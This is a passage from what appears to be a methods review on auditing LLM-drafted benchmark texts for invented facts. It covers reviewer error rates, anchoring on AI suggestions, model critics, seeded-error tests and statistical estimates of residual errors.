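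A frozen text can still contain errors, and question writers, who read closely, will find errors that earlier reviewers missed. The builder then has to correct the document, save a new version, and recheck every question that depends on the changed claim. This is much quicker if each question already has a list of the claims it depends on. For the canal paragraph, the opening date of the Suez Canal would be listed beside the first three questions. If that date is corrected, all three need another check, although only two of their answer keys change. The question about the seas can stay as it is if that part of the text hasn't changed. Without such lists, the safe choice is to recheck every question written about the document.

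### Publishing drafts and edits

Artemova and colleagues released each original model response beside the expert's version. Hisada and colleagues published the text from every stage, its origin, and the physicians' reasons for their decisions. Other researchers can use such records to separate factual corrections from changes of style and to calculate their own edit rates. With a similar log for DisastQA, they could check whether 25% or 35% of the multiple-choice drafts had weak wrong options.

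Pairs of drafts and edited texts still leave out the drafts that reviewers rejected. Beemo's editors could press "Too bad" for a response that needed too much work, including substantial factual changes, or "Already perfect" for one that needed none. The builders discarded both kinds, so readers can't tell from the released pairs how often the models were right or which subjects caused the most trouble. To answer those questions, a builder has to keep the rejected and untouched drafts as well, with the reason for each decision and the source the reviewer used.

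## How often reviewers miss invented facts

A log of edits includes only the errors that reviewers noticed. To measure how many errors reviewers missed, researchers need material whose false claims they already know, usually because they planted the errors themselves.

### Experts checking reports in their own fields

DeepFact-Bench (2026) is the most relevant test. It contains 944 claims from 20 reports that AI research agents wrote. These reports are closer to a benchmark's source documents than the short answers most studies use. For the main test, Huang recruited PhD students to check reports in fields where they had published. The students proposed the research questions, and each chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

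This test covered 621 claims from 15 reports, including 143 hidden checks with known answers. The researchers made 120 of the checks false by altering sentences from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were accurate. The students knew there were hidden checks and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Working alone, the reviewers labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were errors. The reviewers' score also counts the 23 accurate claims, so it gives only a range for how many errors they missed. If they got all the accurate claims wrong, they missed 33 errors (28%), and if they got them all right, they missed 56 (47%).

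Three rounds of audits followed. In each, an AI agent checked the claims and gave its reasons. When the agent disagreed with the current label, the expert compared the agent's evidence with the existing evidence and decided whether to change the label. The first two agents used GPT-4.1 and the third used GPT-5.

| Stage | Hidden claims labelled correctly | Claims that needed expert work | Share of expert time |
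|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

By the end, the experts had correctly labeled at least 107 of the 120 planted errors (89%). Building the whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work, but the audits took the smaller share of that time.

The improvement has several possible causes. The experts saw some claims up to four times, and the agents got better each time. No group rechecked its claims without an agent, so the effect of a second look alone is unknown. The 60.8% figure is also rough, because fifteen reports at three per expert implies only about five experts.

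In the first audit, the experts had mislabeled 40 hidden claims that the agent got right, and after seeing its advice they switched to the right answer on 32. On 23 claims, the experts had been right and the agent wrong, and they switched to the wrong answer on only four. The agent was also wrong on the experts' other 16 errors, and nobody corrected any of them.

### Other reviewers and other texts

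Researchers have also tested reviewers on translations and short LLM answers. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators and experts in natural language processing corrected machine translations of specialised texts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators to compare LLM answers with reference texts.

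| Reviewers | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PhD students (Huang) | Planted errors in LLM-written reports | Found 53–73% of errors |
| NLP experts (*Machine Translation and Post-Editing*) | Errors in machine translations | Changed 81% of errors, fixed 72% |
| Translators (same study) | Errors in machine translations | Changed 63% of errors, fixed 54% |
| Online workers (Jain and colleagues) | True and false sentences from LLM answers | Labelled 75% correctly |
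| Trained annotators (Chen and colleagues) | Supported and unsupported sentences from LLM answers | Labelled about 77% correctly |

The last two rows show accuracy, which can be high even if reviewers miss most errors. If 20 of 100 sentences are false, a reviewer who approves everything is 80% accurate but finds none of the false sentences.

Reviewers do much better when they have an original to compare with. *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech-recognition software. Reviewers can check a dictated note against a recording or a memory of what was said, but an invented fact in a drafted article has no original, so they have to search for evidence that may not exist. According to the same review, omissions are especially hard to spot.

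### Why two reviewers can agree and both be wrong

How often reviewers agree depends on whether they are judging a whole response or specific passages. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), pairs of annotators marked the exact words in LLM answers, summaries and business descriptions that the supplied sources didn't support. The texts came from six models released in 2023. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of the marked passages.

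Two people can agree that a text is faulty without having found the same error, as with SMOL's document about women in film. The 78.8% therefore matters more to an editor who has to correct the text.

Even two reviewers who mark the same words can both be wrong. In Chen and colleagues' study, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and a pair who agreed were right 89% of the time. If each sentence had only two possible labels and the annotators made mistakes independently, an agreeing pair would be right with a probability of

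0.77² ÷ (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.92

The annotators had four labels, so two independent mistakes would match less often and the expected figure would be even higher. The observed figure is lower, which suggests that some sentences mislead both annotators.

Many projects call in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree. Chen and colleagues followed a similar rule for the first third of their data, but added two annotators at a time. If the labels on which the first pair agreed were 89% accurate, about one in nine would be wrong, and no further annotator would check them.

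Annotators can also agree because one defers to the other. In a pilot for DeepFact-Bench, Huang found that second annotators from a slightly different field often followed the first because they lacked confidence. This raised agreement without making the labels more accurate, though the paper gives no figures for the effect.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The students in the DeepFact-Bench test knew that errors were present and still missed at least a quarter of them, so the common explanation that fluent text makes readers less suspicious can't fully explain why reviewers miss errors. None of these experiments tested that explanation by putting the same false claims into polished and clumsy prose and comparing how many reviewers found in each.

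Whether reviewers miss an error may depend more on how plausible it is than on how well the sentence reads. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted 450 errors in 150 academic papers, including typing errors, reversed meanings and absurd insertions. A language model reviewed the papers and missed the plausible errors most often. Human reviewers may miss different kinds of errors.

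There is stronger evidence for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the majority of workers chose 40% of the labels it had suggested. When they could see the suggestions, they chose 81–87% of them, even when the screen told them they came from AI. The share of suggestions that all five workers accepted rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

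The suggestions made the workers more confident but no faster. They also distorted the evaluation of GPT-4, whose average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. A benchmark whose reviewers start from a model's answer key may overstate that model's performance in the same way.

Anchoring may be weaker in fact-checking, because a reviewer can look up a date, whereas these labels were matters of judgement. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, translators left 131 errors unchanged. This could be due to anchoring, but the translators may also not have noticed the errors.

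The evidence that long documents tire reviewers is weaker. In Huang's pilot, annotators concentrated well on the first few claims and less well later, but the paper gives no measurement of the decline. Chen and colleagues suspect that long reference texts, some of them 94,000 characters, explain their annotators' low accuracy. However, an LLM judge also did worse on long texts, with an F1 score of 0.71 when the reference text was under 1,000 characters and 0.62 when it was over 5,000. Fatigue can't explain that drop, so length may make the evidence harder to find. A benchmark builder can separate fatigue from the difficulty of finding evidence by giving reviewers the same documents in different orders and comparing how many planted errors they find early and late in a session.

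The best evidence is about persuasive explanations from a model. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They showed different parts of its output to different groups of workers. The table gives the workers' accuracy on 280 sentences where the checker had low confidence in its verdict.

| What workers saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
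|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The full explanation raised accuracy most when it was right and lowered it most when it was wrong, so it didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. The workers were warned several times that the explanation could mislead them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had already found that people relied too heavily on ChatGPT's explanations when checking facts.

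Wrong advice from a model doesn't always make people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw GPT-5 mini's two most likely answers to a difficult question, each with an explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's suggestions were correct and didn't change significantly when they weren't. Offering two answers may have made people less likely to accept a wrong one, but it did little to help them catch the model's mistakes.

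The experts in the DeepFact-Bench audit resisted 19 of the agent's 23 misleading verdicts. They knew the subject and had written down their own answers before seeing the agent's, and either fact could explain their resistance.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A benchmark builder can test its reviewers by planting errors in the documents, as long as it removes any they miss before release. The share they catch depends heavily on which errors the builder plants. Suppose an accurate article includes the sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911".

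| Seeded error | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|
| Curie won the prize for inventing the bicycle | Notice that it is absurd |
| Curie won the prize in 1913 | Look up the date |
| Curie rehearsed her Nobel lecture in front of her students | Search for evidence and report that there is none |

Only the last of these tests how reviewers handle an invented detail. A reviewer who catches every wrong date may still approve the rehearsal because it sounds reasonable and no source contradicts it. If invented details are the main concern, most seeds should be additions of this kind, and the builder should count "unverifiable" as a correct response.

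Planted errors are often too easy to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so basic that the models immediately got top scores, and making the test harder required deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. Chen and colleagues report a similar problem with detection software. A trained detector had an F1 score of 0.996 on answers that a model had been told to write with errors, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on their own dataset, where the errors had occurred naturally.

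Planted errors can also be too hard to find. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers had to check that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to spot than natural ones, so a test based on them would underestimate how many ordinary bugs reviewers find.

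Edit logs are a good source of realistic errors to plant, because a builder can put back errors that other reviewers have already corrected. These are probably easier to catch than average, since someone has already found them. Mixing old errors with newly invented ones is safer, with results reported separately for each. Those results can also help correct an estimate of the errors left in the finished dataset.

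Seeded errors don't measure false alarms. A reviewer who marks half of every article as doubtful will find most of the seeded errors, but will also send a lot of correct text back to the editor. The builder should therefore include some passages that specialists have already confirmed and count how often reviewers reject them. There is also no good evidence that seeding makes reviewers more careful. The students in the DeepFact-Bench test expected hidden checks and still mislabelled 39% of them.

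### Changing how people review

Reviewers can check a list of claims before they read the article, so that they don't miss a doubtful detail while following the text. The most similar method with a measured gain comes from Xu and colleagues, who split hard questions into smaller parts and asked people to answer the parts on which the model was unsure. Accuracy on one set of factual questions rose by 10 points, but people could also see the model's proposed answers, so splitting the questions may not explain the gain.

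A list of claims is also incomplete, since even Claimify missed about one in eight checkable details. Someone still has to read the whole document, because two claims can each look reasonable alone but contradict each other. A reviewer who reads it last already knows which facts to compare.

Requiring reviewers to cite a source for each claim they approve makes it harder for them to approve one just because it sounds right. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing workers search results and quoted evidence raised their overall accuracy on the difficult sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. But the workers were given the evidence, so the experiment didn't test a rule that reviewers must find it themselves. With practice, the workers' unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. By then, showing them the fact-checker's full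 output made them less accurate.

The main objection to requiring sources is that it takes extra time. Reviewers, like models, can also cite a real page that doesn't support the claim, so the rule should require a short quotation as well as a link. Software can then confirm that the quotation is on the page.

Independent second reviews have a clearer measured benefit. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. That is a modest gain for several times the work, and a majority vote can't correct mistakes that most reviewers share. A builder can look for those mistakes by sending a specialist the disputed claims and a random sample of the claims that reviewers approved without disagreement.

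Requiring two parties to agree before changing a label doesn't always improve accuracy. Huang tested a rule under which both the expert and an AI auditor had to accept each change. The rule blocked some good changes as well as bad ones. It raised accuracy after the second audit from about 86% to 88%, but slightly lowered it after the third, from 90.9% to 90.2%.

Subject experts should find more errors than other reviewers, but the measured advantage is uncertain. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, NLP experts left 19% of the translation errors unchanged, compared with 37% for translators. However, the experts introduced 33 new errors and the translators 26, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Expertise can also be very narrow. In Huang's pilot, a PhD student who specialised in one area of LLM research was often slower and less accurate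 when checking a report on a neighbouring area. A benchmark builder whose articles cover mixed topics may therefore need a different expert for almost every article.

### Model critics and reviewers who use a model

A model critic is a model that flags suspect passages and usually explains what may be wrong with them. McAleese and colleagues trained one, CriticGPT, to review code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT found substantially more of the bugs planted in the code than paid reviewers did, though they also reported many more bugs that didn't exist. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT were more thorough than reviewers alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone. The study tested 2024 models on code, which a reviewer can run to settle a doubt.

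*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how highlighting possible errors, without explaining them, affects professional translators' edits to machine translations. The translations contained 13 serious errors planted for the study, such as changed numbers or an added "not". Translators who saw highlights edited 16–20% more of the planted errors than those who didn't. Only three translators per language worked with each kind of highlight, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

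Most of these translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several found them distracting because they often marked correct text, and some began to ignore them. Translators into Italian edited more than twice as much text with highlights as without them, while translators into Dutch edited a third less.

False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose a collection contains 5,000 claims and 200 of them are false. A critic that flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones will produce 160 correct flags and 480 false alarms, so three out of four flags will be wrong. CriticGPT had a similar success rate on answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Some of the other reported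 problems may have been real but minor.

A critic can also invent the passage it flags. When Parekh and colleagues gave their model large batches of papers, it reported absurd insertions, such as a "telepathic squirrel", that were not in any of them. They recommend smaller batches and an automatic check that each reported passage is in the document. That check takes little compute and removes this kind of false alarm, but it doesn't show whether a real passage is wrong.

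The order in which reviewers see things probably matters as much as the quality of the critic. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text labelling, annotators record their own judgement before they see the model's, to avoid anchoring. The model's judgement sometimes reveals something they overlooked. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which deciding first made people less likely to follow bad advice. For a drafted article, the reviewer could check the claims unaided, then look at the critic's flags and evidence, and see its verdict last, if at all. This takes longer than starting with the flags, but it gives the builder an independent human judgement to compare with the model's.

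Reviewers may also consult a chatbot without telling anyone. The researchers supplied the assistants in these experiments, so the results can't show how common private use is. A chatbot usually replies with a verdict and a confident explanation, much like the help that made Jain and colleagues' workers less accurate when it was wrong. Two reviewers who ask the same chatbot may agree because they received the same answer, so their agreement is weak evidence.

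Su and colleagues banned chatbots in their annotation work, but a ban is hard to enforce when reviewers work at home. It may be more practical to give everyone the same search tool and ask them to record any other help. The builder can also plant a few false claims that popular chatbots wrongly approve. If a reviewer misses many more of these than supervised reviewers do, but catches other planted errors just as often, the reviewer is probably relying on a chatbot.

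## Designing an audit of the finished dataset

Some errors will remain after review, and the builder can only estimate how many. An audit produces this estimate by having people, preferably not the original reviewers, closely check a sample of the finished dataset. The estimate depends on what they count and how they choose the sample, and it will be too low if they also miss errors.

### Counting claims or documents

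Suppose 1% of the claims in a released dataset are false and each document has 40 claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that a document contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^40 = 0.33

The residual error rate is therefore 1% of claims or 33% of documents. Both figures are right, but a reader who takes "1% errors" to mean that 99 documents in 100 are clean will be badly wrong. If every question in a knowledge test depends on three of those claims, about 3% of the questions are affected, which is the rate a user of the test needs.

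Errors often cluster in a few documents, as they did in the investment memos that Luo and colleagues checked. Clustering makes a sample less informative when the auditors check many claims from each document. If they check *n* claims in total, *m* from each document, and the correlation between claims in the same document is *ρ*, the sample is worth only about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent claims. With a correlation of 0.05, checking all 40 claims in ten documents is worth about 136 independent claims, while checking four claims in each of 100 documents is worth about 348. The second plan will miss most contradictions, though, because an auditor has to read the whole document to find them. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend sampling units large enough to be independent, such as whole sentences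 instead of the separate labels inside them. For drafted articles, that usually means whole documents.

### Drawing the sample at random

If auditors draw 200 documents at random and find errors in four, the estimated rate is 2%. The true rate could easily be higher or lower, so the estimate needs an interval. For a sample of *n* documents with an observed rate *p*, the Wilson interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

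where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%. The simpler interval in many textbooks, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 0.1% to 3.9%, which is too optimistic at the upper end. Klie and colleagues advise against it for low error rates and prefer an exact interval, which would be about 0.5% to 5.0%.

The textbook formula for a confidence interval fails when the auditors find no errors, because it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. If 1% of documents were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 therefore puts the 95% upper limit on the share of faulty documents near 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this limit.

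Auditors will also find claims they can't confirm or refute. If ten more of the 200 documents contain an unverifiable claim but no confirmed error, between 2% and 7% of the sample contains a false claim. Reporting only the 2% would treat all the unverifiable claims as true.

Most published audits are too small to estimate the error rate precisely. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed papers introducing text datasets and found that the typical audit sample had 200 items. None of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size. The survey recommends checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. If the true error rate is 5%, a sample of about 500 items gives a margin of error of two percentage points.

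A builder may want to check more documents on subjects where errors are likely. This is fine as long as the estimate gives each group its share of the dataset, not its share of the sample. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 articles about towns:

| Group | Articles | Checked | Faulty | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented towns | 900 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Obscure towns | 100 | 50 | 5 | 10% |

The correct estimate weights each group's fault rate by its share of the benchmark: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. Dividing the seven faulty articles by the 150 checked gives 4.7%, which is too high because obscure towns make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the benchmark.

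*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, used this method to estimate how many relevant papers its screening had excluded. A second reader checked 122 of the 591 excluded papers and found seven that belonged in the review. The raw rate was 5.7%, but the sample had too many papers from small categories, and weighting lowered the estimate to 4.5%, with an interval from 0.7% to 8.4%. The reviewers restored the seven papers and applied the 4.5% only to the 469 that nobody had reread, which suggests that about 21 more relevant papers were excluded.

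A builder who only needs to decide whether a batch is good enough to release can use acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing that takes less work but doesn't estimate the error rate. The auditors agree on limits beforehand, such as usually accepting a batch with 1% errors and usually rejecting one with 3%. Klie and colleagues tried this on a dataset of 3,380 sentences, 6.4% of which had errors. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have meant checking at least 803 sentences. With acceptance sampling, checking one sentence at a time and stopping as soon as the result was clear took an average of 92 checks.

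### Correcting for errors the auditors miss

A large random sample won't reveal errors that the auditors overlook. The builders of TACRED, a dataset of sentences labelled with the relations between the things they mention, checked a final sample of 300 and estimated that 6.7% of the labels were wrong. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* reports that another team later checked every label and found 23.9% wrong. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since a 95% confidence interval around the first estimate reaches only about 10%. The first auditors probably missed errors or applied a looser standard.

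Auditors can correct for missed errors if they know their sensitivity and their specificity, which is the share of sound claims they leave alone. The claims they flag are a mixture of real errors and false alarms, and working backward from that mixture gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose auditors check 1,000 claims and flag 4%, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99. The corrected rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.59, or about 5.1%, which means about 51 claims are false. The auditors found 31 of them, missed 20, and flagged about nine true claims.

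The experts in the DeepFact-Bench test found between 53% and 73% of planted errors. Using those two figures as the sensitivity in the example gives corrected error rates of 5.8% and 4.2%. Specificity matters even more when errors are rare. If it were 0.97 instead of 0.99 in the original example, the corrected rate would fall to 1.8%, because most of the flags would be false alarms. A specialist can largely remove this problem by checking every flag. The builder then only has to divide the rate of confirmed errors by the sensitivity.

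The correction adds uncertainty of its own, since sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for it. In the terms used here, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *π*²*S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *π*)²*C*(1 − *C*)/*m*₀] ÷ (*S* + *C* − 1)

where *r* is the flagged share of *n* audited claims, *π* the corrected rate, *S* the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ known errors, and *C* the specificity measured on *m*₀ claims known to be sound. If the auditors in the example were tested on 50 seeded errors and 200 sound claims, the interval around 5.1% runs from about 1.8% to 8.3%. Auditing an unlimited number of claims would only narrow the margin from 3.2 points to 2.5. Nearly half the uncertainty comes from the test on sound claims, so it would be more useful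 to enlarge that test.

### Comparing two auditors' lists

Two auditors who check the same documents separately can estimate how many errors both have missed. The method needs no seeded errors. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces it to a 1975 suggestion by the mathematician George Pólya. If one reader finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the total is about

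*a* × *b* ÷ *c*

Suppose the first auditor finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and ten of these are the same. The first auditor has found two thirds of the second's errors, which suggests that the first auditor's 20 are about two thirds of all the errors, so the total is about 30. Together the auditors have found 25 different errors, so about five remain undetected.

This estimate works only if the auditors' mistakes are independent and all errors are about equally hard to find. Suppose the dataset also contains 20 convincing invented facts that both auditors miss. Their lists don't change, so the estimate is still five unseen errors, but the real number is 25. The estimate is also too low when both auditors ask the same chatbot and so miss the same errors. It is best treated as a minimum.

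False alarms raise the estimate instead, because two auditors rarely make the same one. If each auditor in the example added five false alarms, the formula would give 25 × 20 ÷ 10 = 50. The same problem occurs in wildlife surveys, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the two-list method to a computer-checked proof. A mistake in a genetic test creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, which makes the population look larger than it is. Auditors should therefore confirm each error before comparing lists, and count it as shared only if both found the same fault in the same sentence.

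### The DelegSearchBench audit

In *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited their benchmark, DelegSearchBench, which tests whether a model can identify when it needs to search for information and which sources are reliable. Each of its 429 items comes with an average of 2.8 real documents needed for the answer, 1.6 irrelevant real documents, and 4.5 false documents written by a model.

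The builders started with real users' questions and retrieved real documents such as official reports. GPT-5.2 then used the most authoritative documents to write a new question, its answer, and a record of the passages that support the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the false documents, each of which had to conflict with something specified in the question. For a question about a company's revenue in the third quarter of 2023, it could write a report for the same quarter of 2022. For a question about FIFA's official statistics, it could write a sports blog with a different number.

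These deliberate inventions are defects only if a careful reader has no way of telling that the document should be rejected.

Models from several families then filtered the items four times, seeing different material each time:

| What the models saw | Why an item failed |
|---|---|
| The question and the documents with the answer | They couldn't reach the answer |
| The question alone | They could answer from memory |
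| The question and one irrelevant document | The document helped to answer the question |
| The question and the false documents | A false document was off-topic, impossible to rule out, or obviously artificial |

Three bilingual graduate students then checked 100 of the items that had passed. The sample covered both languages and every type of item roughly in proportion. The students first practised on 20 other items and agreed on written rules, then worked separately. They could not see the models' explanations of why each false document was false, so they had to find the reason themselves. A majority vote decided each verdict.

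| Check | Items that passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The real documents support the answer | 97 of 100 | 91.5–99.4% |
| The question doesn't give away the answer | 96 of 100 | 90.1–98.9% |
| The irrelevant documents are irrelevant | 95 of 100 | 88.7–98.4% |
| The false documents can be rejected for a visible reason | 96 of 100 | 90.1–98.9% |
| All four | 94 of 100 | 87.4–97.8% |

The false-accept rate was 6%, with an interval from 2.2% to 12.6%. The 16 failures in the first four rows belong to only six items, so faulty items usually failed several checks. In ten other items, only one of the three students saw a fault. Counting these as faulty too would have raised the rate to 16%.

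The failure rate also depends on whether the audit counts items or documents. An item failed the last of the four checks if even one of its false documents was invalid. The 100 items contained about 450 false documents, so four failed items could mean that fewer than 1% of those documents were invalid.

The builders removed the items that the students had rejected. Yao and colleagues state that the published rates describe the pool before this removal, and that measuring the release would require a new sample. A rough estimate is possible without one. The percentages in the paper's table of subject areas fit a pool of 435 items, which suggests that the builders removed six. If 6% of the 335 unaudited items are also faulty, the release contains about 20 faulty items, or 4.7%. Uncertainty in the 6% gives a range of about 1.7% to 9.8%.

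This assumes that the students found every faulty item in their sample. The audit had no seeded errors to test this assumption. If they found only 60% of them, the pool had about 44 faulty items, and 38 of those (8.7%) are still in the release. The students also saw only accepted items, so the audit can't show how many good ones the filters rejected.

### Looking where errors are likely

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find errors to fix, because most of the sampled items are sound. A targeted audit starts with the most suspicious items. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested this approach by planting errors in 15% of a set of artificial records, which were modelled on data that software extracts from scientific papers. Reviewing the most suspicious tenth of the records found 64% of the errors, whereas a random tenth would have found 10%. The missed errors were mostly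 plausible values, so a targeted audit is likely to be weakest at catching convincing inventions.

Targeted audits can also find defects that reviewers missed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used LLMs to look for defects in two benchmarks that experts had already reviewed. In one, the LLMs found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. Auditing 50 complex tasks with five models cost less than $15, but experts still had to check the findings.

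The share of faulty items in a targeted audit is not an estimate of the share in the whole dataset. One team examined a small, skewed sample of TACRED and put the error rate at around 50%, about twice the rate later found in a check of the full dataset.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected 106 of the 1,082 annotations in a benchmark of questions about long, real documents. Zhang found the errors mainly by checking questions where one system's confident answer had scored zero. In one case, Amazon's allowance for returns had fallen from 156 to 62, but the answer key gave the change as 60.3% instead of −60.3%. For another ten questions, the file supplied with the benchmark was the wrong document.

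The 106 corrections amount to 9.8% of the annotations, but according to the paper, the overall error rate remains unmeasured because nobody has audited a random sample. Zhang reviewed all 208 questions marked "Not answerable". Among the other questions, if the system Zhang used to find errors gave the same wrong answer as the key, it got a point and nobody checked the answer. Zhang also left about 95 disputed answers unchanged because the evidence didn't settle them. The corrections may favour the system, since they mostly concern questions on which it had lost points.

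If software chooses which items people review, the error rate among the unreviewed items follows from a formula in *Auditing the Judge* (2026):

rate among unreviewed items = overall rate × (1 − share of errors caught) ÷ (1 − share of items reviewed)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are faulty, and software flags 200, including 40 of the faulty ones. The 800 unflagged documents contain the other ten, a fault rate of 1.25%. In practice the builder doesn't know the overall fault rate or the share of faulty documents the software catches, and has to check some of the unflagged documents to find out.

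*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from ten people's real conversations with an AI companion, rewritten to protect their privacy. Models wrote the reference replies and identified the earlier messages each reply needed. A different model then checked all 1,533 chat items and flagged 443 for serious concerns. People compared flagged items with the conversations and confirmed defects in half to three quarters of them, depending on the type of item.

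They also read 119 items that the model had not flagged and found no faulty replies or references. Dividing 3 by 119 gives an upper limit of about 2.5% on the share of faulty items, so up to 27 of the roughly 1,090 unflagged items could be faulty. This estimate assumes that the 119 were a random sample and that the readers missed nothing.

The number of flags depended heavily on the instructions. The first version described one type of item incorrectly and gave no guidance on another. After the researchers corrected the instructions, the number of items with major findings fell from 952 to 633, although the items had hardly changed.

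The benchmark's 3,312 written questions were in much worse condition. The auditing model found content defects in 51.3% of them. Many of these defects arose because the questions were written before the text was frozen, and a late rewrite of the conversations then changed some facts. For example, a question might ask about a Tuesday when the message it cited now gave the day as Wednesday. Repairs and replacements reduced the rate to 28.8%. Both percentages are based on a model's judgments, so they include its mistakes.

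### Using a model as the auditor

A builder can correct a model's verdicts with the same formula used for a person's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a set of examples that the model also judges, and using their labels to estimate the model's sensitivity and specificity. But those labels cost money that the builder could spend checking the dataset directly.

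Choi and colleagues compared the two options in October 2026. They audited models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but the same arithmetic applies to auditing a dataset. Eight models judged one another's answers on two benchmarks, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each. Using a model judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

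Some of the unhelpful judges were quite accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting for its mistakes would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Like a human reviewer, a judge can have high accuracy and still miss most of the errors.

A finished benchmark should have few errors, which makes the problem worse. If a model can judge an unlimited number of claims for free, the number of human labels it needs, divided by the number a direct audit needs, is

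[(1 − *π*)√(*C*(1 − *C*)) + *π*√(*S*(1 − *S*))]² ÷ [*π*(1 − *π*)(*S* + *C* − 1)²]

with the same symbols as before. Suppose 5% of claims are false and the judge catches 64% of them, which is about what EAVer managed with unsupported claims. If the judge also flags 5% of the true claims, it needs 3.2 times as many human labels as a direct audit. If it flags only 1% of them, it needs 0.75 times as many.

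Even the second result is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that people already have enough known errors to test the judge on. When 5% of claims are false, finding 50 natural errors means checking about 1,000 claims, which is already a good audit. Seeded errors take less work to obtain, but they may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The judge also costs money. For the six pairs that saved labels, Choi and colleagues calculate that the judge saves money only if a human label costs more than $0.09 in the best case and $21.55 in the worst.

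A model's confidence ratings can still improve a human audit slightly. The researchers grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its confidence ratings and simulated people checking a random sample from each group. Weighting each group by its size kept the estimate accurate even though the ratings were unreliable. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when labels were allocated in proportion to group size and 4.6 when every group got the same number. Plain random sampling would have given an error of about 2.8 points, so proportional allocation helped a little and equal allocation made the estimate much less accurate.

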